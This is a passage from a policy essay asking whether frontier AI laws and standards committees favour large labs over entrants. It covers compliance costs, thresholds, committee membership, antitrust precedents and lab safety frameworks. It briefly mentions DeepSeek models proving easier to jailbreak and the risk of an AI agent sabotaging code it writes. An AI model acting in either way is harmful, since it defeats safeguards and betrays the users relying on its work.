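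The estimates depend on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) are used to train the model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the three parts came to about €0.8m, or 1.34 per cent of an investment of €61m. For one trained with 10^26 FLOP, they came to about €1.4m, or 0.07 per cent of an investment of €2 billion. As a share of investment, the smaller developer would pay nineteen times as much. Critics of regulation expect this pattern, since much of the cost is fixed. But 1.34 per cent is still very little, and a company that can raise €61m to build a model is unlikely to abandon it over another €0.8m.

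The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a red-teaming programme, and it counted only the extra work that the law would add. This omission matters a great deal for entrants, because a company without a testing team would first have to build one. In the worked example, it is equivalent to counting the $5m that every company pays but not the $4m per point that a company pays for being behind. The actual cost could also be higher or lower than the estimate because no technical standard yet specified what the draft article required.

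According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission's impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated a much larger added cost, 6 to 10 per cent of investment, for "high-risk" systems. The estimate does not cover general-purpose models, which are a separate category in the Act.

The closest thing to an official US estimate of the compliance burden is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the total was much too low. The head of a payments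 company guessed that compliance could cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their guesses for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Official paperwork estimates have also been unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Still, even 1,140 hours is less than one employee's working year, and the rule applied to companies with the most advanced models or very large computing clusters.

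Neither California nor New York seems to have published an estimate of what developers will spend complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The added cost is probably low for the largest developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

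That supports the critics' premise that a standard near current practice costs incumbents little. But the critics also assume that entrants pay more, and most entrants don't have to pay anything.

### Who has to comply

Coverage under the main frontier AI laws depends on a model's training compute and, in the American laws, also on the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions |
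|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for the riskiest models | 10^25 FLOP | The EU's AI Office can add smaller models, and a developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500m, including affiliates |
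| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same revenue line as California |

SB 53 sets different requirements for two groups of developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the strictest rules apply only to the large developers, and that an Illinois law and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, use the same definition.

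Very few companies exceed both American thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses data from Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of well-known models. As of May 2026, that data showed three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, because labs seldom disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, but the missing models are more likely to come from Anthropic and Google than from a start-up.

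The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is lower and has no revenue test. CSIS counts around fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which also relied on Epoch AI, counted about thirty publicly available models above 10^25 a year earlier, so outsiders disagree even about how many models the EU's threshold covers.

As these bills moved through the legislatures, their thresholds went up, or at least the provisions aimed at cheaper models disappeared. One would expect the thresholds to have come down if large labs had been using the laws to burden small competitors. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models that cost as little as $10m in compute. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's output, if they cost at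 least $5m. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, probably prompted that clause, which is not in the final Act. Only a Michigan bill, which is not close to passing, would still cover models that cost about $5m, and then only if the developer has spent $100m on compute over the past year.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of generative AI by about 80 per cent since 2023, giving the leading companies a strong reason to look for protection. It also warns that they could use their expertise to define legal categories so that the compliance burden falls on other firms. The motive is plausible, but R Street offers no example of a frontier AI law that does this, and a revenue threshold of $500m puts the burden on the leading companies themselves.

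Exempting small developers can also exempt models with weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that trains more efficiently can stay below the threshold while its competitors have to comply, in which case the rule raises the incumbents' costs and helps the entrant.

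### What happened under a law without such thresholds

AI oversight laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but economists have closely studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR covers companies of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it gives some idea of how an AI law with no exemption for small firms might affect competition.

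Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking each quarter which apps were still available and which were new. Their method often found new apps only some time after launch, so it would have undercounted apps launched in the last few quarters. To correct for this, they compared apps from different periods that they had first seen at the same age.

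Janßen and colleagues found that over a third of the available apps left the market when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches, so the loss was not limited to unpopular apps. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

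The estimate that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps is doubtful. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before. A loss that large from the GDPR should have appeared in Apple's store too.

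The fall in new launches is stronger evidence that the law had an effect, because launches also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But launches had begun to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute the early decline to developers anticipating the law, which is plausible because it had passed in 2016, but a market that was filling up would look much the same. The law also applied to nearly every app worldwide with European users, so there was no good comparison group.

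A second study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), examined whether large companies gained by tracking the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 top websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15 per cent for EU residents. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Facebook and Google gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

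This is better evidence for the critics than the app study, because it shows a shift toward large firms, though mostly a temporary one. The mechanism also differs slightly from the one in the worked example. Small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, and this could happen even to an AI developer that is exempt from a law because it falls below the compute threshold. A hospital choosing between two models may ask both companies for a published safety framework, even if the law requires only one of them to have it.

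### When the large firm can do its own testing

Toy safety testing is an example of a requirement that a large firm could meet in-house. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many for lead paint, and some of the best-known recalls were Mattel's. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required makers of children's products to have their products tested by an accredited third-party laboratory. But the Act also let the Consumer Product Safety Commission accredit a manufacturer's own laboratory if the Commission found that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one and had safeguards against pressure from management. In 2009 the Commission accredited laboratories owned by Mattel.

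A company that sells millions of each toy can spread the cost of a laboratory across them. Someone who makes wooden trains in a workshop has to pay an outside laboratory to test each design and may sell only a few dozen. In 2011, three years after passing the Act, Congress amended it to spare the smallest manufacturers some of the testing. The episode shows that a rule can end up easier to meet for the company whose failures helped to prompt it than for smaller firms, and that an exemption for those firms can come years later. It isn't evidence that Mattel wanted the testing requirement, which followed its own recalls.

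An AI law that let labs with accredited in-house testing teams evaluate their own models would have a similar effect. Requiring everyone to use an outside evaluator would narrow the gap, because large labs and new entrants would buy from the same suppliers. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation would cost about €100,000 for a model at 10^24 FLOP and €410,000 at 10^26. Evaluation was the compliance cost that grew fastest with model size, while documentation cost every developer the same €360,000. A requirement for independent testing may therefore burden small developers less than a requirement for documentation. Illinois has made third-party evaluation mandatory, while California and New York considered the requirement but removed it.

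### Growing into the rules

Thresholds protect companies that stay small, but the entrants that matter most for competition are those that grow. A rule that exempts a company only until it becomes a serious competitor could still protect the incumbents.

Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found only two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It forecast 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030. The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, since one lab may release several a year. But as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross thresholds that only a few giants could cross in 2025.

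This is why the choice of threshold has become contentious. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On compute alone, the worry that it would cover more companies over time is fair, but Sacks exaggerated it. At The Future Society's 2023 prices, a model at 10^25 FLOP took an investment of €234m, more than most start-ups will ever raise, but the price is falling.

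A revenue test holds up better, because cheaper computing doesn't make it easier to earn $500m. A company that crosses the line can usually afford to comply. If it starts as far behind as the entrant in the worked example and needs $25m to reach the required score, it would spend 5 per cent of its revenue. That is a substantial expense, especially if the company is still losing money, but far more manageable than a bill larger than its entire revenue. The estimates for existing laws are also far below $25m. However, the revenue test counts affiliates, so a small developer that comes under the control of a large company may move into the strictest group without any increase in its own sales.

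The exemption does less to reduce the labs' motive for using oversight rules against competitors than the worked example suggested. In that example, the entrant's exit was worth $100m to the leading lab, but no lab would gain that much from the exit of a start-up with $10m in revenue. The rivals worth removing are those big enough to take customers away, and they are likely to be close to the threshold or already over it. A lab that wants to use the rules this way will probably target companies like the second lab in the example, and present laws do not prevent it from doing so.

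SB 53 requires a yearly review of its thresholds from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies such policies should cover among the choices California still has to make. Maldonado wants Congress to order a regularly updated definition based on what models can do, instead of relying on a fixed compute figure. Without such a definition, a review could still lead to a higher compute threshold that keeps up with the frontier, or to extending the law to smaller developers. The statute's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. A lab that wanted to burden its competitors could cite those findings when asking for the law to be extended.

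SB 53 may also burden companies that build on open-weight models, because it counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning toward a model's training compute. On one reading, a start-up that makes modest changes to a model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations has a frontier model of its own, even though it spent almost nothing on training. The revenue test would still exempt it from the strictest rules. According to CSIS, companies that fine-tune models have light duties in Europe.

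Companies that release open-weight models may face a bigger problem than the size of the fine or fee. They can test a model before release as well as anyone, but they could not meet a future standard that required continuous monitoring of use. The worked example priced each missing point at $4m, but these companies could not buy the missing points at any price, even if their revenue had grown far past the threshold.

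## Who writes the technical standards for AI

Whether a future standard requires continuous monitoring of use will depend on who drafts it. The critics' second premise is that incumbents have the access to do the drafting. Large technology companies clearly have that access in Europe's main AI committee, but frontier labs hold few of the seats there, and companies with seats have not always gotten the text they wanted.

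### How a committee reaches agreement

Most formal standards bodies admit people through national organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company pays its national body a membership fee and joins the "mirror committee" that follows a particular European or international committee. The national body can then appoint the company's employees as experts on the committee itself. Employers pay for the experts' time and usually their travel. A multinational can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

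Experts draft the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. A convenor chairs each group and judges when it has reached consensus, which means that no important interest keeps up serious opposition on a major point, even if some members still disagree. A European draft then normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then to a formal vote by the national bodies.

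Persistence matters more in this process than having a seat on a committee. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Someone from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, while some other experts had been doing standards work for twenty years. Someone who joins after the group has settled a text's structure can usually argue only about its wording.

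Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a working group often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame." If a lab submits its internal rules for monitoring AI agents and nobody else submits anything, the group will probably start by editing the lab's rules.

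The best evidence on how commercial stakes affect committees comes from the economist Timothy Simcoe's 2012 study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. The task force took longer and longer to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. The more commercial groups were slower to finish standards, but not to finish documents that went through much the same process without becoming standards. The delays therefore probably came from arguments over who would gain, not simply from harder technology.

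Simcoe's result is about delay, and does not show that the companies with the most at stake got the standards they wanted. Internet companies also needed some standard, because their equipment had to work together, whereas a company facing a safety standard may be content if the committee never finishes.

### The bodies that matter for AI

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Europe's committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission has asked the committee for standards to support the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education. One subject is human oversight, which in this part of the Act mostly means that a person must be able to understand, override and stop a system. The request does not cover the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, so JTC 21 is not currently writing standards for how frontier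 labs oversee their models. A later request could give it that job.

The international counterpart is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, in which each participating country has one vote. JTC 21's official scope, reproduced in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, requires the European committee to consider adopting SC 42's standards. A company can therefore influence a European standard by first getting its preferred wording into the international one. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors listed for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on. Six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42.

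In the United States, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on AI after inviting comments, so companies can argue for changes but have no vote. The guidance can still acquire legal force. Texas's 2025 AI law, for instance, gives a defence to companies that discover a violation through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one.

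NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its ability to test models counts against the critics' premise. But it tests by agreement with the labs, which may value the relationship partly because it lets them explain their methods to the people who write the guidance.

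The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of these bodies that frontier labs run. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as how to carry out a safety framework, and no government has to adopt them. The reports could still matter under the "best practices" clause in California's SB 53, because a group of the largest developers is an obvious place to look for an industry consensus. The labs have also more recently proposed a standards body of their own.

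### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to it. It added people identified in other members' posts or in conference profiles, for a total of 143.

| Employer | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
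| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, from medical-device makers to telecoms firms, although the report's title refers to "Big Tech". Most of these European companies had one representative, while the large American companies sent more people each. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Huawei had four.

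Very few of these people work for frontier labs. The report names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven of the people identified, or about 5 per cent, work for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Google owns a frontier lab, and it is reasonable to include the other two because they train their own models and have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM, Oracle and Philips may want light rules for their own reasons, but they have no obvious interest in making OpenAI's way of monitoring agents compulsory. The number of people working for frontier labs could be higher, since consultants do not have to disclose publicly who pays them.

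The count also misses at least a quarter of the experts, since the Commission put their number at more than 200. A consultant who sells advice on AI rules has much more reason than a civil servant to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect some members to advertise their membership more than others.

The European Commission now disputes that most of the experts come from industry. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them. It based this on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025. In January 2025, however, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

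The two counts may differ because membership changed between them, because they classify consultants differently, or both. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, corporations and consultancies make up 55 per cent of the committee. If self-employed consultants are counted as independents, industry could easily lose its majority even if the members stayed the same. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public.

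National committees decide how each country votes. Among the few that publish their membership, industry held more than half of the places in France, Britain and the Netherlands. The British committee had two civil-society members out of 89. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee has agreed.

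Several participants described companies using their presence in many countries to make one opinion look like many. One unnamed expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and make much the same point, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw employees of one company, representing different countries, defend each other's comments. These recollections come from people who lost some of the arguments, but they are consistent, and the rules make the tactic easy because participants hear only an expert's name and country during meetings.

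### What the companies obtained

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. SC 42, the international committee, already had a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. The Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also the editor for the European work.

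The companies were well placed to steer the drafting, because many of them already followed a finished text, ISO/IEC 42001, and one of their own people was the drafter. They failed because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international standard's definition of risk, a company might have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to decide what it could keep.

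In October 2026 the Commission cited the resulting European standard, EN 18286, in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. It is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these do not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with EN 18286.

Before that defeat, though, the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but none offered proof, and Simcoe's study suggests that committees slow down without anyone planning it when a lot of money is at stake. Companies benefited either way, because the late standards were, as Gardhouse and colleagues report, a key reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December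 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The postponement helps large and small providers alike, so it is closer to dilution than to entrenchment.

The remaining standards were due by the end of 2026. To speed them up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let small drafting groups finish the most delayed texts, and to allow publication straight after a successful enquiry, without the formal vote. The decision was understandable, but it gives more influence to the few experts who had been able to attend meetings all along.

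The Commission's power to refuse a standard is the strongest check on the committee. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. If the Commission finds a finished standard inadequate, it can decline to cite it and write its own "common specifications". But officials can recognise a text that conflicts with the Act much more easily than one that complies with it but suits one company. If ISO/IEC 42001 had used the right definition of risk, the companies might well have succeeded.

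### Access to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice

JTC 21 has no request covering general-purpose models, so the EU's Code of Practice is more relevant to frontier labs. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before the first draft.

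The AI Act gives model providers a more direct role than other participants in drawing up codes of practice. The AI Office may invite providers to participate in the drafting, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process". In practice, providers attended the general meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs.

Before the Code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in a report that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). Near the end of the drafting, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati complained that several leading American providers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this concern, but Oueslati is one of those colleagues, so the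 two complaints are not independent.

When the Commission announced the process, it said that the chairs needed to hear directly from model providers because those companies would have to follow the Code, and that the AI Office would make minutes of the workshops available to all participants. This is a fair reason to hold such meetings, but it does not quite answer the complaint, because other participants can learn from the minutes what a lab said but cannot challenge it while the chairs are still deciding.

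On paper, this process comes close to being evidence against the critics' premise, because independent experts drafted the Code. The labs' strongest advantage may have been that the Code is voluntary. A code that no major lab signs is nearly useless, and the chairs knew it. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed. A company that can refuse to sign has influence over the drafters that no university or charity has. Separate workshops made that influence easier to use, but equal access wouldn't have removed it.

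### Developers inside a state committee

China's main committee for AI security standards is TC260, which works under the country's standards administration and its internet regulator. Chinese developers take part in its working groups. The preface to a national standard lists the organisations that drafted it, and these regularly include large technology companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, as well as state institutes and universities. In 2016 the committee also admitted a few foreign companies, including Microsoft and Intel.

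The companies' position differs from their position in Europe mainly because the state decides what the standards are for. Under TC260's requirements for generative AI services, developers must test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about content that the government forbids. A developer can help decide how to sample answers or how high the pass rate should be, but it can't realistically argue that the tests should cover something else. Its engineers may still steer the technical details toward what their company already does, and an official who wants a workable standard quickly has good reason to let them.

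Unlike Europe's committee, China lists in each finished standard the companies that helped write it, but not who proposed which clause.

### Two cases of abuse

Two American court cases show what people with access to a committee can do to a competitor, and where the law stops them.

*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. One paragraph required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler heated without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one with a built-in time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

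A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. James and other company officials met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. James drafted the letter and Hardin suggested changes. It went to ASME's staff under the name of another McDonnell & Miller executive, and the staff, as was routine, passed it to Hardin for a reply. Hardin's answer, which the full subcommittee never saw, went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe.

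McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. Hydrolevel found out the following year and complained. By then, James chaired the subcommittee. ASME conceded that the code didn't forbid time delays, but customers remained wary and Hydrolevel later went out of business.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable under antitrust law, by six votes to three, because Hardin and James had acted with the authority that ASME's name gave them. The Court reasoned that a standards body facing liability would watch its volunteers more carefully. Hardin and James did the damage by interpreting the code without changing its text, so the case shows that a standard can be abused after a committee adopts it. Oversight standards for AI will also need much interpretation, for example to settle whether a new monitoring tool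 is equivalent to the one in the text.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law, often without changes. The code allowed steel conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and proposed that the 1981 edition allow it too. One of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting, where any member could vote.

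Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies packed the meeting with 230 new members. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships, registration and travel. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, where group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The members voted 394 to 390 against plastic conduit.

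The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The association allowed plastic conduit in low buildings in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987, so the vote delayed full approval of a competitor's product by six years. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8m in damages, which antitrust law triples.

Allied relied on a rule in American antitrust law that lets companies petition the government even if their aim is to hurt a competitor. It argued that the rule applied because a code so widely adopted was effectively legislation. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body with no official authority from any government, and its members included companies with money at stake. Allied could still present accurate scientific evidence to the association and lobby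 legislatures, but the rule did not protect it from liability for filling the meeting with voters who shared its interest in keeping out a rival.

The damages in *Allied Tube* covered only the harm the association's code did in the market by itself, not the harm from governments turning the code into law. For a mandatory oversight standard, that second harm would be the larger one. The ruling also doesn't apply to a company that sends knowledgeable people to every meeting, submits its own practice as the first draft and argues for it honestly. No one has shown a lab in JTC 21 behaving nearly badly enough to make *Allied Tube* relevant, and a European committee would come under EU competition law in any case.

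### Funded seats, balanced votes and disclosure

The EU already funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work. According to the European Commission, their combined grants average about €4.2m a year, which covers standards for all kinds of products, not only AI. They have no vote on the final text, but they have more influence than that suggests. The small-business organisation convenes the working group that was responsible for the quality management standard, on which the large American companies lost. The trade unions' organisation leads the task group on inclusiveness and publishes the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), one of the few public accounts of the committee's work.

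For oversight of frontier models, the difficulty would be finding experts to represent the public. None of the four organisations exists to address the risk that an AI agent might sabotage the software it writes, and the people who could represent the public on that question mostly work at a few universities, non-profits and government institutes, or at the labs. Grants would have to be large enough to pay such an expert to attend meetings for several years.

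Balanced voting is the usual American safeguard. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has long considered a committee balanced if no single interest group holds a majority of the seats, or more than a third when the standard concerns safety. JTC 21 would fail the stricter test, because Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporations made up 38 per cent of its members, even without counting the consultants.

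Such a limit protects the public against industry but does little for entrants. Google and a start-up that releases open-weight models would both count as producers, although a duty to monitor use would suit Google and ruin the start-up. A committee could meet the test even if three labs held a third of the seats and their smaller competitors held none. To prevent entrenchment, the rules would have to limit the seats held by each company and its affiliates, and count consultants toward their clients' limits. *Allied Tube* also shows that safeguards have to cover every stage. The expert panel in that case approved plastic conduit, but an open meeting with hardly any safeguards overturned the decision. The association now requires people to have been members for 180 days before they can vote.

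Disclosure would be easier than either remedy. Working documents are confidential, and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identities or employers. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert. Because outsiders cannot see the drafting history, it is almost impossible to prove or disprove that someone steered a standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules cover disclosure and conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that the conflict rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of the expertise it needs. This is a good argument against the conflict rules, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, since a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. On disclosure,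 the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which partly depends on selling standards.

The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the decision encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested ways to do so, though these are not binding.

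Governments could also take the drafting away from industry committees. Paskov and colleagues proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers write and regularly update the EU's standards for testing general-purpose models. They suggested placing the group in either the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. The forum already tries to balance interests, and in November 2026 its members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Independent drafters would have no product to protect, but they would still need to know which monitoring methods had failed inside the labs and why. Labs can withhold that information no matter who writes the standards.

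## Company safety frameworks as the model for codes and laws

Labs sometimes publish what drafters need. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release, and by the end of 2025 the EU, California and New York had adopted rules that relied on plans of this kind. This is the best-documented case for testing the critics' third premise, that adopted texts follow the labs' practice. The texts follow it closely in form, but the American laws leave out the most demanding promise in the original plans, and none of the texts requires a particular oversight method.

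### From company policy to public promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and promised to test for them. Each level of capability had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

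OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it rated high or lower.

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 similarly promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's and say many modeled theirs on it. They also call the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

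Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, said in a Senate press release that, to create a level playing field, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by AI companies. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." The resemblance is therefore not in dispute, but it is harder to determine how much of the labs' practice became law, and why.

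### What the texts added

Three American states have adopted essentially the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template". In 2026 New York repealed the version of the RAISE Act it had passed a year earlier and replaced it with California's language, nearly word for word. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects. Three states following the labs' practice is therefore not much stronger evidence than one state doing so.

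The EU's version is the safety and security chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice.

| Element | Labs' earlier practice | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Each lab sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Evaluation before release | Common, with results in a public "system card" | Company evaluates the model and reports to the EU's AI Office | Company publishes a summary by the time of release |
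| Safeguards | Depend on thresholds; some labs promise to stop without them | Company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Company describes its safeguards and must apply them as described |
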